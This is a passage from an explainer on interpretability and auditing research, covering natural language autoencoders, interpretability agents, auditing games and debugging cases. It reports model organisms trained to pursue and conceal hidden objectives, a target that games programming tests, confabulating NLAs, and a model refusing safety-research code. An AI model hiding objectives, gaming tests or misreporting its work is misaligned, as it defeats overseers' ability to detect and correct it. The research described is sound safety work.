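The number α sets the strength of the edit. At 0.5 and above, "rabbit" disappeared, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The edit changed the rhyme as intended only about half the time, and some completions were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the whole activation with the rebuilt one had no effect on Opus 4.6. It worked consistently on Claude Haiku 3.5, with an NLA trained at the layer where earlier research had located the planning, so the choice of layer may explain some of the failures.

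A vector made from text full of mice might make the word "mouse" more likely whether or not the model had a plan. A second experiment avoids that problem. The prompt asked for an odd number but also contained a formula that rewarded even ones, and Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA's text and steered the model with the difference between the original and edited vectors, odd answers became more common, even though the edit contained no numbers. The effect depended on small details of the prompt, and the setup did not appear to replicate on Anthropic's public interface.

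In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) accept that these edits identify states that influence the output, but object that the results don't establish what those states are. For example, a stored instruction and a belief about rewards could respond to the same steering in the same way.

### Hidden codes

The verbalizer and reconstructor train together, so they could develop a private code. For instance, the verbalizer might encode information in the number of commas, which no human reader would notice. To test for this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the texts, shuffled their parts and translated them into French, any of which should break such a code. The FVE fell only slightly, and the drop did not grow during training. Condensing the texts to two or three sentences lowered the FVE much more, but condensing also removes content.

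In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, Denamganaï (2026) gave the texts to a reconstructor from a different family of NLAs. This reconstructor did as well as the original for Qwen2.5-7B but worse for Gemma 3 12B, which suggests that the Gemma pair had developed some conventions of its own.

### Which claims to believe

NLAs often confabulate. In one example from Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), an NLA attributed the phrase "Wearing my white jacket" to a prompt that did not contain it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 split the Opus 4.6 NLA's texts into separate claims and compare them with the input. According to Zhang and Turner's summary, the input supported 64% of claims about themes, 28% about named entities and 24% about details. For a passage on Korean history, the NLA correctly identified the subject but named a historical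 source that the passage did not mention.

Claims that also appeared in the NLA's texts for neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. Anthropic's researchers therefore read the texts for themes, trust a specific claim more when it recurs, and look for independent confirmation. This approach is sensible, but more than a third of the thematic claims were still wrong. Neighbouring activations also share nearly all their context, so the same error could recur in several of their texts.

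The study covers only claims about the input, which anyone can check against the transcript. Auditors most want claims about what the model is doing with that input, but nobody has a comparable error rate for those. This is Šekrst and Geld's main practical objection. Researchers can confirm an ordinary hypothesis by steering or by inspecting training data, but they have a known answer for a hidden objective only in a model organism, so the advice to confirm is hardest to follow in the cases that matter most.

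### Why a better reconstruction need not be a truer description

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat throughout training. One might expect it to fall, since false claims should not help the reconstructor. In partial support of that reasoning, deleting a true claim raised the reconstruction error more than deleting a false one, but the pattern was noisy.

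In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) replicated NLA training on three open models and found that unsupported claims and writing defects increased as reconstruction improved. In Anthropic's four released NLAs, the source text contradicted or failed to support between 76% and 93% of assertions. The NLAs' texts were still very informative, since another language model that read only those texts could pick the true continuation of the passage out of ten candidates at least 96% of the time.

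In one example, the source text gives the singer Jonn Hart's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, and the NLA produces "Kristopher Ellis", "Scott Gellell" and "Tracy Ellzell". All three names are wrong, but they correctly indicate that the passage is about somebody's real name, and two of them resemble Grizzell. A wrong name of the right kind can probably still move the reconstruction closer to the original activation.

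Zhang and Turner tested an extreme version of this by telling Claude to make every statement in the warm-start summaries false. Claude Opus 4.8 then judged how many of the resulting NLA's claims were plausible, meaning true of the input text.

| Warm-start summaries | FVE after warm start | Final FVE | Plausible claims after warm start | Plausible claims at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.61 | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
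| Deliberately false | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

Even when 99.3% of an NLA's claims were implausible, it could rebuild activations almost as well as the ordinary one. This was partly because Claude kept quoting the last word of the passage correctly while inventing everything else. Zhang and Turner trained another NLA using only the last paragraph of each summary, which describes the final token, and it reached an FVE of 0.67. *Some observations about NLA explanations* found the same dependence in Gemma, where removing the last paragraph hurt reconstruction far more than removing the other two. An NLA may therefore reach a high FVE on these small models by identifying little more than the last word and the general subject.

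These experiments used a small, fairly old model and a fifth of Anthropic's training documents. The Opus 4.6 NLA produced far more accurate claims, though its FVE of 0.61 was lower than the 0.70 of Zhang and Turner's ordinary NLA. Larger models may well produce better descriptions, but FVE is a poor measure of whether they do.

Denamganaï proves that no reconstruction score can show whether a reader will understand the text correctly. Suppose a verbalizer always wrote "calm" for angry passages and "angry" for calm ones, and the reconstructor swapped the words back. The reconstructions would be as good as if the verbalizer had used the right words, but a human reader would be wrong every time.

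Denamganaï also measured how well the texts help a reader tell a true account of a conversation from close but false ones. On this scale, 0% is the score without relevant evidence and 100% is perfect. A language model given the NLA's text scored 12% for Qwen and about 25% for Gemma. With the transcript, it scored between 92% and 100%. The NLA's texts were much better for identifying which conversation an activation came from than for telling true accounts from false ones. This fits Šekrst and Geld's argument that reconstruction rewards text for identifying a state, whether or not it explains what the state does.

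### What NLAs can bring out

These results show that the texts can't be taken literally, but they can still be useful. Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B to judge a blogger's age group, the historical period of a book and the native language of an essay's writer. With almost all of 32 phrasings of the request, Qwen was more accurate when it read NLA texts of its own activations than when it read the document. The activations apparently contained information that Qwen does not normally report. However, the verbalizer could have recovered some of the document and drawn the inference itself, so this result doesn't fully exclude text inversion. Claude Opus 4.8 did much better from the documents alone.

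NLAs also give sensible descriptions of vectors unlike those in their training. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* tested them on word arithmetic, such as taking the activation for "king", subtracting "man" and adding "woman". With activations taken at the word itself, the NLA's text named the target word, here "queen", in 80 to 87% of samples and almost never mentioned the subtracted word. Given the difference between the activations of a Taboo model and its original, NLAs recovered the secret word for most of the models. In Anthropic's auditing game, an auditor with an NLA but no access to the training data found the planted motive 12 to 15% of the time, compared with less than 3% with other tools.

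### Information that may not fit into words

An NLA can describe only what its verbalizer can put into words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that a model with a backdoor (a planted behaviour that a secret trigger sets off) might be unable to state the trigger, even though a simpler method could detect it in the activations. They do not know how common this is, but say it has not hindered their audits so far.

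There is good evidence that the NLA's texts omit some of the information in activations. Denamganaï gave two models multiple-choice questions with a hint in the prompt and checked whether removing the hint changed the answer. A probe could detect from the activation whether the hint had caused the answer, but the NLA's texts never mentioned the hint. The words "the hint decided the answer" would have been enough to report this, so the omission can't be due to a limit of English. A more likely explanation is that training never rewarded the verbalizer for including this information.

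Lek and colleagues show that training on squared error can fail to reward useful information. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point up, down, left or right, and the text describes it only as horizontal. The reconstructor still has to choose between left and right. If it chooses right, the squared error is 0 when the activation points right and 4 when it points left, for an average of 2. Without the text, the same choice gives errors of 0, 4, 2 and 2 across the four directions, which also average 2. The text rules out half the possibilities without reducing the average error.

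Statements about causes are particularly rare. In *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026), AI agents predicted whether a given edit to a prompt would change a model's behaviour. Their predictions were no better with access to an NLA, an activation oracle or a sparse autoencoder than with the transcript alone. The NLA's texts usually mentioned both the edited feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but they stated that one caused the other for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour. The agents could not run experiments on the target model, so the test measures how useful the texts are by themselves. An auditor could still use the texts to decide which experiments to run.

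### Costs and improvements

Reinforcement learning for the 27-billion-weight Gemma 3 took a day and a half on 16 high-end chips and raised its FVE from 0.38 to 0.71. Using an NLA also takes a lot of compute. At 500 tokens of text per activation, describing every token of a 10,000-token transcript means generating 5 million tokens, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider much longer transcripts impractical. Auditors must therefore choose which parts of a long transcript to run the NLA on, and running it on everything a model writes during training would take too much compute.

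Shorter texts would help. *NLA explanations can be shortened* reports that a small penalty on length made the texts for Qwen3-8B about 40% shorter and lowered the FVE by only 0.015. Bazzani and Mossing reduced the number of texts by averaging neighbouring activations and describing the average. Averaging worked well for detecting passages where a model had invented facts, because the signal ran through the whole passage. It worked badly for secret words, because they appeared mainly at one position and the average diluted them.

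Bazzani and Mossing also gave the verbalizer activations from 28 layers and a summary of earlier positions, which improved results on most of their tests. During training, every score rose over the first 100 steps, but some, including the score for mentioning a plausible method on mathematics problems, then fell even as reconstruction kept improving.

Lek and colleagues changed the reward instead. Their Flow-NLA has the reconstructor use the text to remove random noise from an activation, so a text earns reward for ruling out possibilities even if the average stays the same. This kept most of the gains in usefulness and slowed the growth in unsupported claims. Bazzani and Mossing had a language model reward true claims and penalise false ones during a final 50 training steps, which made the checkable claims considerably more accurate. When they applied this reward throughout training, the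 texts became vague and full of hedges, because a judge can rarely prove such claims false.

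## Language models that run their own experiments on a network

An NLA's text can suggest a hypothesis about a network, but someone still has to test it. A language model can test the hypothesis if it can choose inputs for the target model and see what happens inside. Researchers call a language model set up this way an agent. It writes experiments, an ordinary program runs them, and the results go into the agent's next prompt.

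### The loop and the tools

Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, describe an agent built on Claude Opus 4.1 that repeats three steps:

1. It reads the results of its last experiments.
2. It writes down three to five hypotheses that could explain them.
3. It requests new experiments and gives a reason for each.

The agent stops when it gives a final hypothesis and requests nothing more. Some agents have less freedom. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando's feature-labelling system follows a fixed pipeline, and its coordinating agent is instructed not to invent new tasks.

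Suppose the target model has to continue "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", and the agent sees that one attention head copies information from "Mary". The head might copy the first name in the sentence or the name that appears only once. The agent can swap the first two names to get "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to". The first name is now John, but Mary is still the name that appears once. If the head still copies from "Mary", the agent can drop the first-name hypothesis.

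Haklay and colleagues' agent has three main tools for looking inside the model. The simplest shows a head's attention pattern, which is how much weight the head puts on each earlier token. Many heads put much of their attention on a marker at the start of the prompt, whatever the prompt contains, so the tool leaves that marker out and rescales the rest to sum to 1. If a head puts 0.6 of its attention on the marker, 0.3 on "Mary" and 0.1 on "store", the tool shows 0.75 for "Mary" and 0.25 for "store".

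The logit lens applies the model's last step, which scores every possible next token, to an activation from the middle of the network. This shows roughly what the model would predict if it stopped there. Suppose the activation is (2, 1), the weights for "Mary" are (1, 0) and those for "John" are (0, 1). Leaving out a normalisation step, the scores are 2 and 1. The model turns scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each and dividing by the total, which gives 0.73 for "Mary" and 0.27 for "John".

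The third tool is activation patching, the same kind of swap between prompts that Huang, Geiger and colleagues used to test descriptions of neurons. While the model processes "The capital city of Italy is", the agent replaces one component's output with what that component produced when the prompt named Germany. If "Berlin" becomes more likely, the component carries information about which country the prompt names. If nothing changes, the component may have no effect on the model's answer, or it may carry something that both prompts share, so the agent has to try a different pair of prompts. Patching is the only one of these tools that tests for causal effects, and the agent's instructions require it to use patching before reaching a conclusion.

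### Early agents

*FIND* (Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2023) tested an early version of this idea on more than 2,000 small functions with known correct descriptions. One function returns the capital of any country, except that it returns "undefined" for countries in South America. The language model agents could run a function on any input but could not see its code. The best agent, built on GPT-4, adequately described 52% of the functions. Agents often found the general rule but missed an exception like South America. Weaker models sometimes invented a function's output instead of running the function.

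Experiments did not always help. On functions that detect a topic, GPT-4 scored 56% when it had to choose every input itself, because it tended to start with common words like "apple" and "dog", which reveal little about a function that responds only to arachnids. It scored 89% when it only read ready-made examples, and the same when it could also experiment after reading them. On functions that look up facts, such as capitals, adding experiments to the examples raised its score from 74% to 92%.

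In *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (2024), Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues moved on to real networks that process images. Their agent, MAIA, tests hypotheses by generating and editing pictures, for instance by adding antelope horns to a horse. Its descriptions of neurons were often as good as those of human experts with the same tools. People still had to steer it away from confirmation bias and from drawing conclusions from a handful of images. As a partial remedy, MAIA could ask a fresh copy of its underlying model, which had not seen the earlier experiments, to describe what some images had in common.

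### Six published circuits

Haklay and colleagues tried their agent on six language-model circuits that human researchers had already explained. The smallest has eight attention heads that help GPT-2 Small complete acronyms. The largest has 64 heads that LLaMA-7B uses to keep track of which object is in which box. The Mary and John task, called indirect object identification, accounts for two of the six because researchers had studied it in two models.

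The agent received a list of the components in each circuit and had to say what each one does. Researchers have other automatic methods for finding the components. After the agent had described every component, Claude grouped those with similar functions. GPT-5 then acted as judge and matched each description to one of the published ones. Over three runs on each circuit, the agent made 6,382 tool calls, an average of 14.2 calls over 4.5 rounds for each component.

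For comparison, the researchers gave the same language model the results of a fixed set of experiments and had it write its description in a single pass, much as GPT-4 did when labelling neurons. The agent did no better overall than this single-pass approach. Descriptions from both systems often, but not consistently, matched the published ones.

Haklay and colleagues distrust the test, so they doubt both that language models are already fairly good at explaining circuits and that letting them design experiments wastes compute. The judge's task was also quite easy. It chose among two to seven published descriptions, depending on the circuit, so a vague description could easily be matched to the right one.

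### Why agreement with published work can mislead

Some of the published answers were doubtful. Earlier researchers had labelled one head in the model Pythia-160M a "previous-token" head, meaning that it attends to the token just before the current one, but the agent's experiments did not consistently show this. Haklay and colleagues checked the head on 150 passages of ordinary text, and the previous token got the most attention in only 42% of cases. That is probably far more than chance in a passage of any length, so the label has some basis, but it leaves out most of what the head does. An agent that reported this accurately would lose marks for disagreeing with the label. The researchers found similar problems with several heads in the box-tracking circuit.

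Comparing final answers also doesn't measure how a system reached them. In one experiment, the agent replaced Mary and John with a company and its client to check whether a head responded to grammatical roles or to the idea of giving. A system that works in a single pass can't test its guesses this way. Such testing should matter most for a network nobody has studied, where first guesses are more likely to be wrong, but the agent's scores didn't reflect it.

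The most serious problem was memorisation. When Haklay and colleagues asked Claude what it knew about the indirect object identification circuit, it listed the heads by layer and number, with the function the original paper gives each one, without running any experiments. GPT-5, the judge, also showed signs of remembering the paper. A reader of the agent's work would probably not have noticed Claude's memorisation, because Claude did not mention that it recognised the task, mostly avoided the paper's terminology, and still made mistakes in its answers.

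Claude could guess a paper's conclusions without remembering the paper. For the box-tracking circuit, it proposed an algorithm much like the published one without running any experiments. Researchers have explained only a few kinds of circuit in detail, so a model that has read about interpretability can often guess what a head does from the task alone.

### Adding noise to the evidence

To find out whether the agent used its experiments at all, Haklay and colleagues corrupted the results. They shuffled each result at random and mixed the shuffled version with the real one:

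reported result = (1 − α) × real result + α × shuffled result

Here α is the share of noise. In this made-up example, the logit lens gives probabilities for four words:

| Next word | Real | Shuffled | Reported at α = 0.5 | Reported at α = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mary | 0.80 | 0.06 | 0.43 | 0.21 |
| John | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| store | 0.06 | 0.80 | 0.43 | 0.65 |
| drink | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.09 |

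The scores of both systems dropped sharply once α went above 0.7. An agent that relied only on memory would do equally well at every noise level, so both systems used the evidence. Below 0.7 the scores barely changed, which is harder to interpret. The systems may have filled the gaps from memory, or they may have recovered the real pattern, because each shuffle puts the false peak somewhere different while "Mary" keeps appearing.

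The test can't show how much memory helped when the results were clean. A model that would otherwise rely on a remembered answer may give it up when the evidence against it is strong. A better test would use circuits that the model can't have read about, but few people have the time to work out new ones just to test an agent.

### Swapping weights

Haklay and colleagues propose a measure that doesn't require a published answer. If two attention heads do the same job, swapping their weights should have little effect on the model's output. An attention head has one set of weights that determines which tokens it attends to and another that determines what it copies from them. The researchers swap one set at a time between two heads, measure how much the model's predictions change, and average the two results to get a distance between the heads.

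They use these distances to score how well a system has grouped the heads. For each head, let a be its average distance to the others in its group and b its average distance to the nearest other group:

score = (b − a) / (the larger of a and b)

If a is 0.1 and b is 0.4, the score is 0.3 / 0.4 = 0.75, so the head fits its group well. If the two distances are swapped, the score is −0.75. The table gives average scores for the five circuits tested this way.

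| Circuit | Random groups | Published groups | Agent | Single pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mary and John, GPT-2 Small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | −0.08 |
| Mary and John, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.00 |
| Coloured objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Box tracking | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 |

Both systems beat random grouping in every case, and neither clearly beats the other. The published groups usually do better than both, so the human researchers had found something that the language models mostly missed. For four of the five circuits, groupings that scored well also tended to agree with the published ones, which suggests that the measure reflects something real.

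However, it replaces only part of the old test. An agent that grouped the heads perfectly would get the same score even if it described every group wrongly. Haklay and colleagues call it a proof of concept.

### Finding a planted flaw

Model organisms also come with a reliable answer to check against, because their flaws are planted. Researchers call the search for a planted flaw an auditing game. Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes the best-known example.

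The planted flaw concerns reward models, the networks that score a language model's answers during training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues explain that the target first learned from documents about an invented University of Oxford paper. According to this paper, all reward models share 52 biases, such as favouring recipes that contain chocolate and penalising advice to see a doctor. Further training taught the target to act on 47 of these biases and to hide that it was doing so. To win, the investigator has to discover that the target is exploiting what it has learned about the errors of reward models, not just notice a symptom such as chocolate in odd places.

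Three of the four human teams that played this game found the hidden objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) introduced three agents to automate such work. The investigator agent, which could chat with the target, analyse training data and use interpretability tools, won 13% of the time. If its runs were independent, 20 runs would include at least one win about 94% of the time, but someone would still have to pick out the correct report.

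The other two agents had narrower jobs and did better. One builds tests for a behaviour that a researcher specifies, and Anthropic reports that 88% of its tests measured what they were supposed to. The other holds hundreds of conversations with the target at once to look for anything worrying, and it found 7 of 10 planted behaviours.

In 2026 Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave agents an NLA and had them play the hidden-objective game on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5. They chose Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the investigator because it had no memorised knowledge of the original game. In a typical win, the agent asks for a recipe, gets one with chocolate in it, and runs the NLA over the reply. Some of the NLA's texts describe the chocolate as a known reward model bias. These texts come mostly from the marker that opens the assistant's turn.

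Some agents won without access to the training data, but their NLA was not entirely independent of it. The NLA started as a copy of the flawed model, whose weights already contained what it had learned from the Oxford documents. This does not make the test unfair, because an auditor of a real model would also start from a copy of it. The choice of layer mattered more, since NLAs trained on a later layer produced text that mentioned individual biases but never reward models. The investigator agent's 13% and the 12 to 15% for agents with an NLA are not directly comparable, because the grading rules changed from the 2025 study to give more credit for evidence from a model's internals.

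Agents could do worse when they had more training data to search. Those that could search only the pretraining data, which contained the Oxford documents, often searched for "reward model" and found the documents almost immediately. Agents that could also search data from later stages of training succeeded less often. They mostly looked in the later data, apparently because they expected misbehaviour to come from there. An NLA improved the success rate of agents with all the data, but it did not help those with only the pretraining data, who already had a faster method.

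### Tools that work alone but do not help an agent

An agent that is good at finding one planted flaw may be bad at finding others. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore built AuditBench, a set of 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. One behaviour is flattering users, another is subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another is arguing against specific laws to regulate AI. Each behaviour appears in four models that were trained differently. They learned it from either conversations that show the behaviour or documents that describe it, and were then trained not to confess it by one of two methods.

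The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. It could always chat with the target, and in most conditions it had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it made ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any of them was right. This scoring is generous, because if an auditor reported ten suspicions about a real model, someone else would have to check them all.

Three of the tools change how the target produces text. Text completion has it continue a passage outside the usual chat format, user sampling has it write the user's next message, and prefilling makes it start a reply with chosen words.

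| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, user sampling or prefilling, with prompts by the agent | 34.5–35.0% |
| Prefilling, with prompts by a second model | 51.6% |
| User sampling, with prompts by a second model | 53.2% |
| Text completion, with prompts by a second model | 58.0% |
| Summaries of conversations run by Petri, another auditing agent | 30.9% |
| Steering the target toward honesty | 22.3% |

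The best tools use only the target's inputs and outputs. In one case, the target gave only positive feedback to researchers at Anthropic and treated everyone else normally. When it had to write the user's messages, it wrote messages in which the user claimed to work at Anthropic. The agent then compared how the target treated people from different companies and found the bias in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on some versions of the model. None of the interpretability tools helped with this behaviour.

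Interpretability tools helped in some cases. On one model that opposed AI regulation, the agent succeeded in 1 of 16 runs by chat alone, 8 with a sparse autoencoder and 14 with an activation oracle, but it succeeded in 15 with the best prompting tools. Across all models that learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession, interpretability tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger training, they lowered it by more than 3 percentage points. On the hardest models, which had learned from conversations and had the stronger training, no tool raised the rate by more than 2.1 points.

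Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap. A tool can produce accurate evidence about a hidden behaviour without making the agent any more likely to find that behaviour. One reason is that agents often don't use their tools. In two thirds of the runs where text completion was available, the agent never called it. This explains why having a second model write the prompts made such a difference.

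Tools can also distract the agent. Targets steered toward honesty often confessed to faults they did not have, and the agent spent its time investigating those faults. Agents that read Petri's summaries questioned the target about a third as often as agents without the summaries, and missed behaviours they would otherwise have found.

Agents also failed to work out what the evidence meant. One target cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that returned only the answers the tests expected. The sparse autoencoder showed features for the input and output formats of programming contests, which was a good clue, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code and never checked for that kind of cheating. It could easily have verified the right hypothesis but did not think of it.

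The 2026 survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* points out that an agent that studies only behaviour can still be valuable if its explanations predict what the target will do next. Such explanations are enough to tell whether a fault exists, but repairing it in the weights also requires finding out where it is.

Sheshadri and colleagues expect the gap to narrow as agents improve, and models far more capable than Haiku 4.5 are now available. The targets may have been unusually easy, because narrow training of this kind tends to leave clear traces in a model's activations. A fault that arose gradually during ordinary training could be harder to find.

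### How much more agents might do

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives some idea of how fast agents are improving at research. When OpenAI's researchers gave agents tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the agents completed an estimated 46% without help in October 2026, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. As The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks that take researchers* (2026) notes, the mix of tasks also changed, so part of the improvement may come from researchers learning what to delegate.

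Explaining a circuit has usually taken several people much longer than eight hours, so it is more like a series of these tasks than a single one. If an investigation consisted of three two-to-four-hour tasks, and success on each were independent, the agent would have completed all three about 1% of the time in March and 10% in October. People can improve those odds by checking the work after each step.

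Success also depends heavily on the kind of task. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software*, reports that OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the running of finished models. Patching one head after another and recording the results is routine work that agents can probably take over soon. Choosing the right hypothesis is harder to delegate. OpenAI's researchers still criticised their agents' research judgement, and poor judgement also held back the agents in AuditBench when they had good evidence. An explainer might also misreport its findings, which is a good reason to keep a full record of its experiments so that people or other models can rerun them.

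## What counts as a bug in a trained network, and how its cause is found

A bug is behaviour that departs from what a system's makers intended. Somebody has to decide that a behaviour is a bug before an agent can look for its cause, and this is often harder to decide for a trained network than for ordinary software.

If an accounting program crashes whenever a customer's name contains an apostrophe, nobody wanted that, and the programmers can start looking for the faulty line. A neural network rarely fails like this, because it does the same kind of arithmetic on any input and always produces some output. Its faults look like ordinary answers. If a model says that 14 × 12 is 158, anyone can check the arithmetic and see that it is wrong, even if its developers never wrote down that it should multiply correctly. If it says that rent control does more harm than good, there is no comparable way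 to check whether the answer is a fault. One developer may want the model to report what most economists think, another may want it to stay out of policy debates, and often nobody has decided which it should do.

Whether a refusal is a bug also depends on what the developer wants. In its system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the report published with the model in 2026, Anthropic treats refusing to help with AI safety research as a fault. Opus 4.6 refused 14% of a set of such requests, down from around 60% for earlier models. In one case, it refused to write code that would disguise safety tests so that a model could not tell it was being tested. Anthropic considers this legitimate research, but a developer more worried about misuse might want the model to refuse.

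Programmers can usually check a program against a specification or a set of tests. Developers of language models write some guidance, such as Anthropic's constitution for Claude, but no document gives the right output for every prompt. Benchmarks fill part of the gap, but *A Systematic Approach for Large Language Models Debugging* (2026) points out that they may not reflect how people use a model, and that newer fields may have none.

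### Data, reward and weights

A programmer can fix a bug by changing the faulty line of code, but the weights that produce a network's wrong output may be the correct result of its training. If somebody labels photographs of wolves as dogs, a network that calls wolves dogs has learned the labels correctly. Editing its weights would fix only that copy, and the next network trained on the same labels would have the same fault.

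Researchers also look for bugs in the training data. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) used SAE features to search the public training data of the language model Tulu 3, and found that the model had learned to add "I hope it is correct" when a mathematics prompt had a particular format.

When the fault is in the weights, it helps to know which part of the network to retrain. *Debugging and Runtime Analysis of Neural Networks with VLMs (A Case Study)* (Hu, Gopinath and colleagues, 2025) splits an image classifier into an encoder, which turns a picture into a vector, and a head, which turns the vector into a label. It then fits a formula that translates the classifier's vectors into those of CLIP, a model trained on captioned pictures. Suppose the classifier labels a truck as a car. If CLIP's labelling method gives "truck" for the translated vector, the encoder probably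 worked correctly and the head caused the error. By this test, about 60% of ordinary errors came from the head, while 90% of the errors caused by deliberately altered pictures came from the encoder. The diagnosis depends on how accurate the translation is, and Hu and colleagues leave the repair to future work.

### English prompts, Russian answers

Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. In one case, the model replied in Russian to a distressed user who wrote that their mother was asleep in the next room and that they were drinking vodka.

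The NLA's texts mentioned Russian before the word "vodka", an obvious possible cause, appeared. According to the system card, the text for "sitting" described the message as broken English, "likely translated from Russian". An SAE feature for Russia was also active before "vodka". When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "vodka" to "champagne", the model still answered in Russian.

They then examined five transcripts, each with a switch to a different language. In each, the NLA's texts repeatedly mentioned that language long before the model used it, and almost never mentioned other foreign languages. An NLA that mentioned foreign languages at random would not produce this pattern.

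The texts were about the user's supposed native language, which suggested that some of the fine-tuning data (example conversations used late in training) might consist of prompts translated into English from other languages, with the replies left in the original language. A model trained on such pairs would learn to detect faint signs of a foreign speaker and answer in that speaker's language. The researchers looked for data like this and found it.

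This discovery is the strongest evidence in the case because it doesn't depend on whether the NLA's texts are accurate, but it falls a little short of proof. The direct test would be to train one copy of the model with the mismatched pairs and one without, which would also show whether removing them fixes the fault. Neither Fraser-Taliente and colleagues nor the system card reports such a test or a repair.

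### The answer that was always 48

While working on a geometry problem during training, Opus 4.6 repeatedly calculated that the area of a triangle was 24 but kept writing 48. It remarked on the mistake several times, at one point with "I keep writing 48 by accident", and then gave 48 as its final answer. Anthropic calls this behaviour answer thrashing.

Anthropic hypothesised that the model had memorised a wrong answer, and tested this by computing an attribution graph, which estimates how features influence one another and the output. The graph linked the answer 48 to a feature that promotes "48" and was already active while the model was reading the problem, before it had calculated anything. The training records supported the hypothesis, since the answer key for this problem was wrong and training had rewarded the model for saying 48. Anthropic often saw the same behaviour on other problems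 with wrong answer keys.

The training algorithm worked properly. The bug was in the reward, which treated 48 as the right answer. The natural repair is to correct the answer key and train again, but the system card does not report whether anyone did so. Anthropic's later system card for Claude Mythos Preview also covers answer thrashing. *Answer Thrashing*, an online summary of that card, reports that the behaviour appears in about 0.01% of transcripts, roughly 70% less often than in Opus 4.6. Cleaner answer keys could explain the drop, but so could many other differences between the two models.

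### Why 9.11 seemed bigger than 9.8

In 2024, many language models ranked 9.11 as bigger than 9.8. Steinhardt's talk that year, *Scalably Understanding AI with AI*, uses this error to demonstrate Monitor, a tool from the research lab Transluce. Monitor shows which neurons are strongly active on a prompt, with an automatically written description of each. It also groups similar neurons and lets the user switch them off.

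Transluce found that neurons related to Bible verses and to dates, such as that of the September 11 attacks, were active in Llama 3.1 8B. This suggested that the model was treating 9.8 and 9.11 as verses or dates, since verse 9:11 comes after 9:8. Switching off these neurons let the model answer correctly.

A reader commenting on *Introducing Transluce*, the lab's founding letter, used Monitor on a similar mistake. Llama had answered that "berry" contains no Rs. The active neurons included groups related to currency and Indian cities, presumably because "Rs" is short for rupees. After the reader suppressed those neurons, Llama gave the correct answer, two.

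These experiments provide stronger evidence than observing which neurons are active, because they change the neurons and measure the effect. But a model that gives two answers nearly equal probability might switch between them under almost any disturbance. A better check would use many questions and compare the result with switching off the same number of randomly chosen neurons. Suppression is also a crude repair, since the model presumably uses its rupee neurons to answer questions about prices in Delhi.

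Even here, whether the model's answer counts as a bug depends slightly on what the user means, because version 9.11 of a program comes after version 9.8. The prompt alone is ambiguous, but somebody who asks which number is bigger almost certainly means decimals, so few people would defend the answer.

### Finding the features behind bad advice

Looking for the cause of a fault among the most active neurons or features can mislead, because many of them have nothing to do with the fault. *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, 2025), written for OpenAI, describes a way to narrow the search. The researchers studied a model that had been fine-tuned to give inaccurate health information and had also begun to give harmful or hostile answers on other subjects.

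OpenAI's earlier method compared the model with a well-behaved version and picked the features whose activations differed most. That requires a second model, and the features that differ most may not cause the bad answers. The newer method needs only the faulty model and prompts that it sometimes answers well and sometimes badly. For each feature, it estimates how much the loss on a given answer would rise if the feature were set to its average level. A higher loss means the answer becomes less likely.

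attribution = −slope × (activation − average activation)

The slope is how fast the loss changes as the feature's activation increases. Suppose a feature has an activation of 3 on some prompt and an average of 1. If the slope is −0.2 for the bad answer, the attribution is −(−0.2) × (3 − 1) = 0.4. If the slope is 0.1 for the good answer, the attribution is −0.1 × (3 − 1) = −0.2. The difference of 0.6 makes the feature a possible cause of the bad answer. A feature with an activation of 10 still has an attribution of zero if its slope is zero for both answers.

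Dupre la Tour and Mossing averaged these differences over 35 pairs of good and bad answers and kept the top 100 features. They separately tested each feature by suppressing it in the faulty model or amplifying it in a well-behaved one, and had GPT-5 grade the new answers. Their top 100 included more features that changed the behaviour than the older method's top 100 did. The same was true for a second model, which sometimes endorsed users' beliefs when it should not have.

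One feature ranked first for both models. It is most active on heated political writing, and Dupre la Tour and Mossing call it the "provocative" feature. Amplifying it raised misaligned answers by 53% and unwanted endorsements by 40%.

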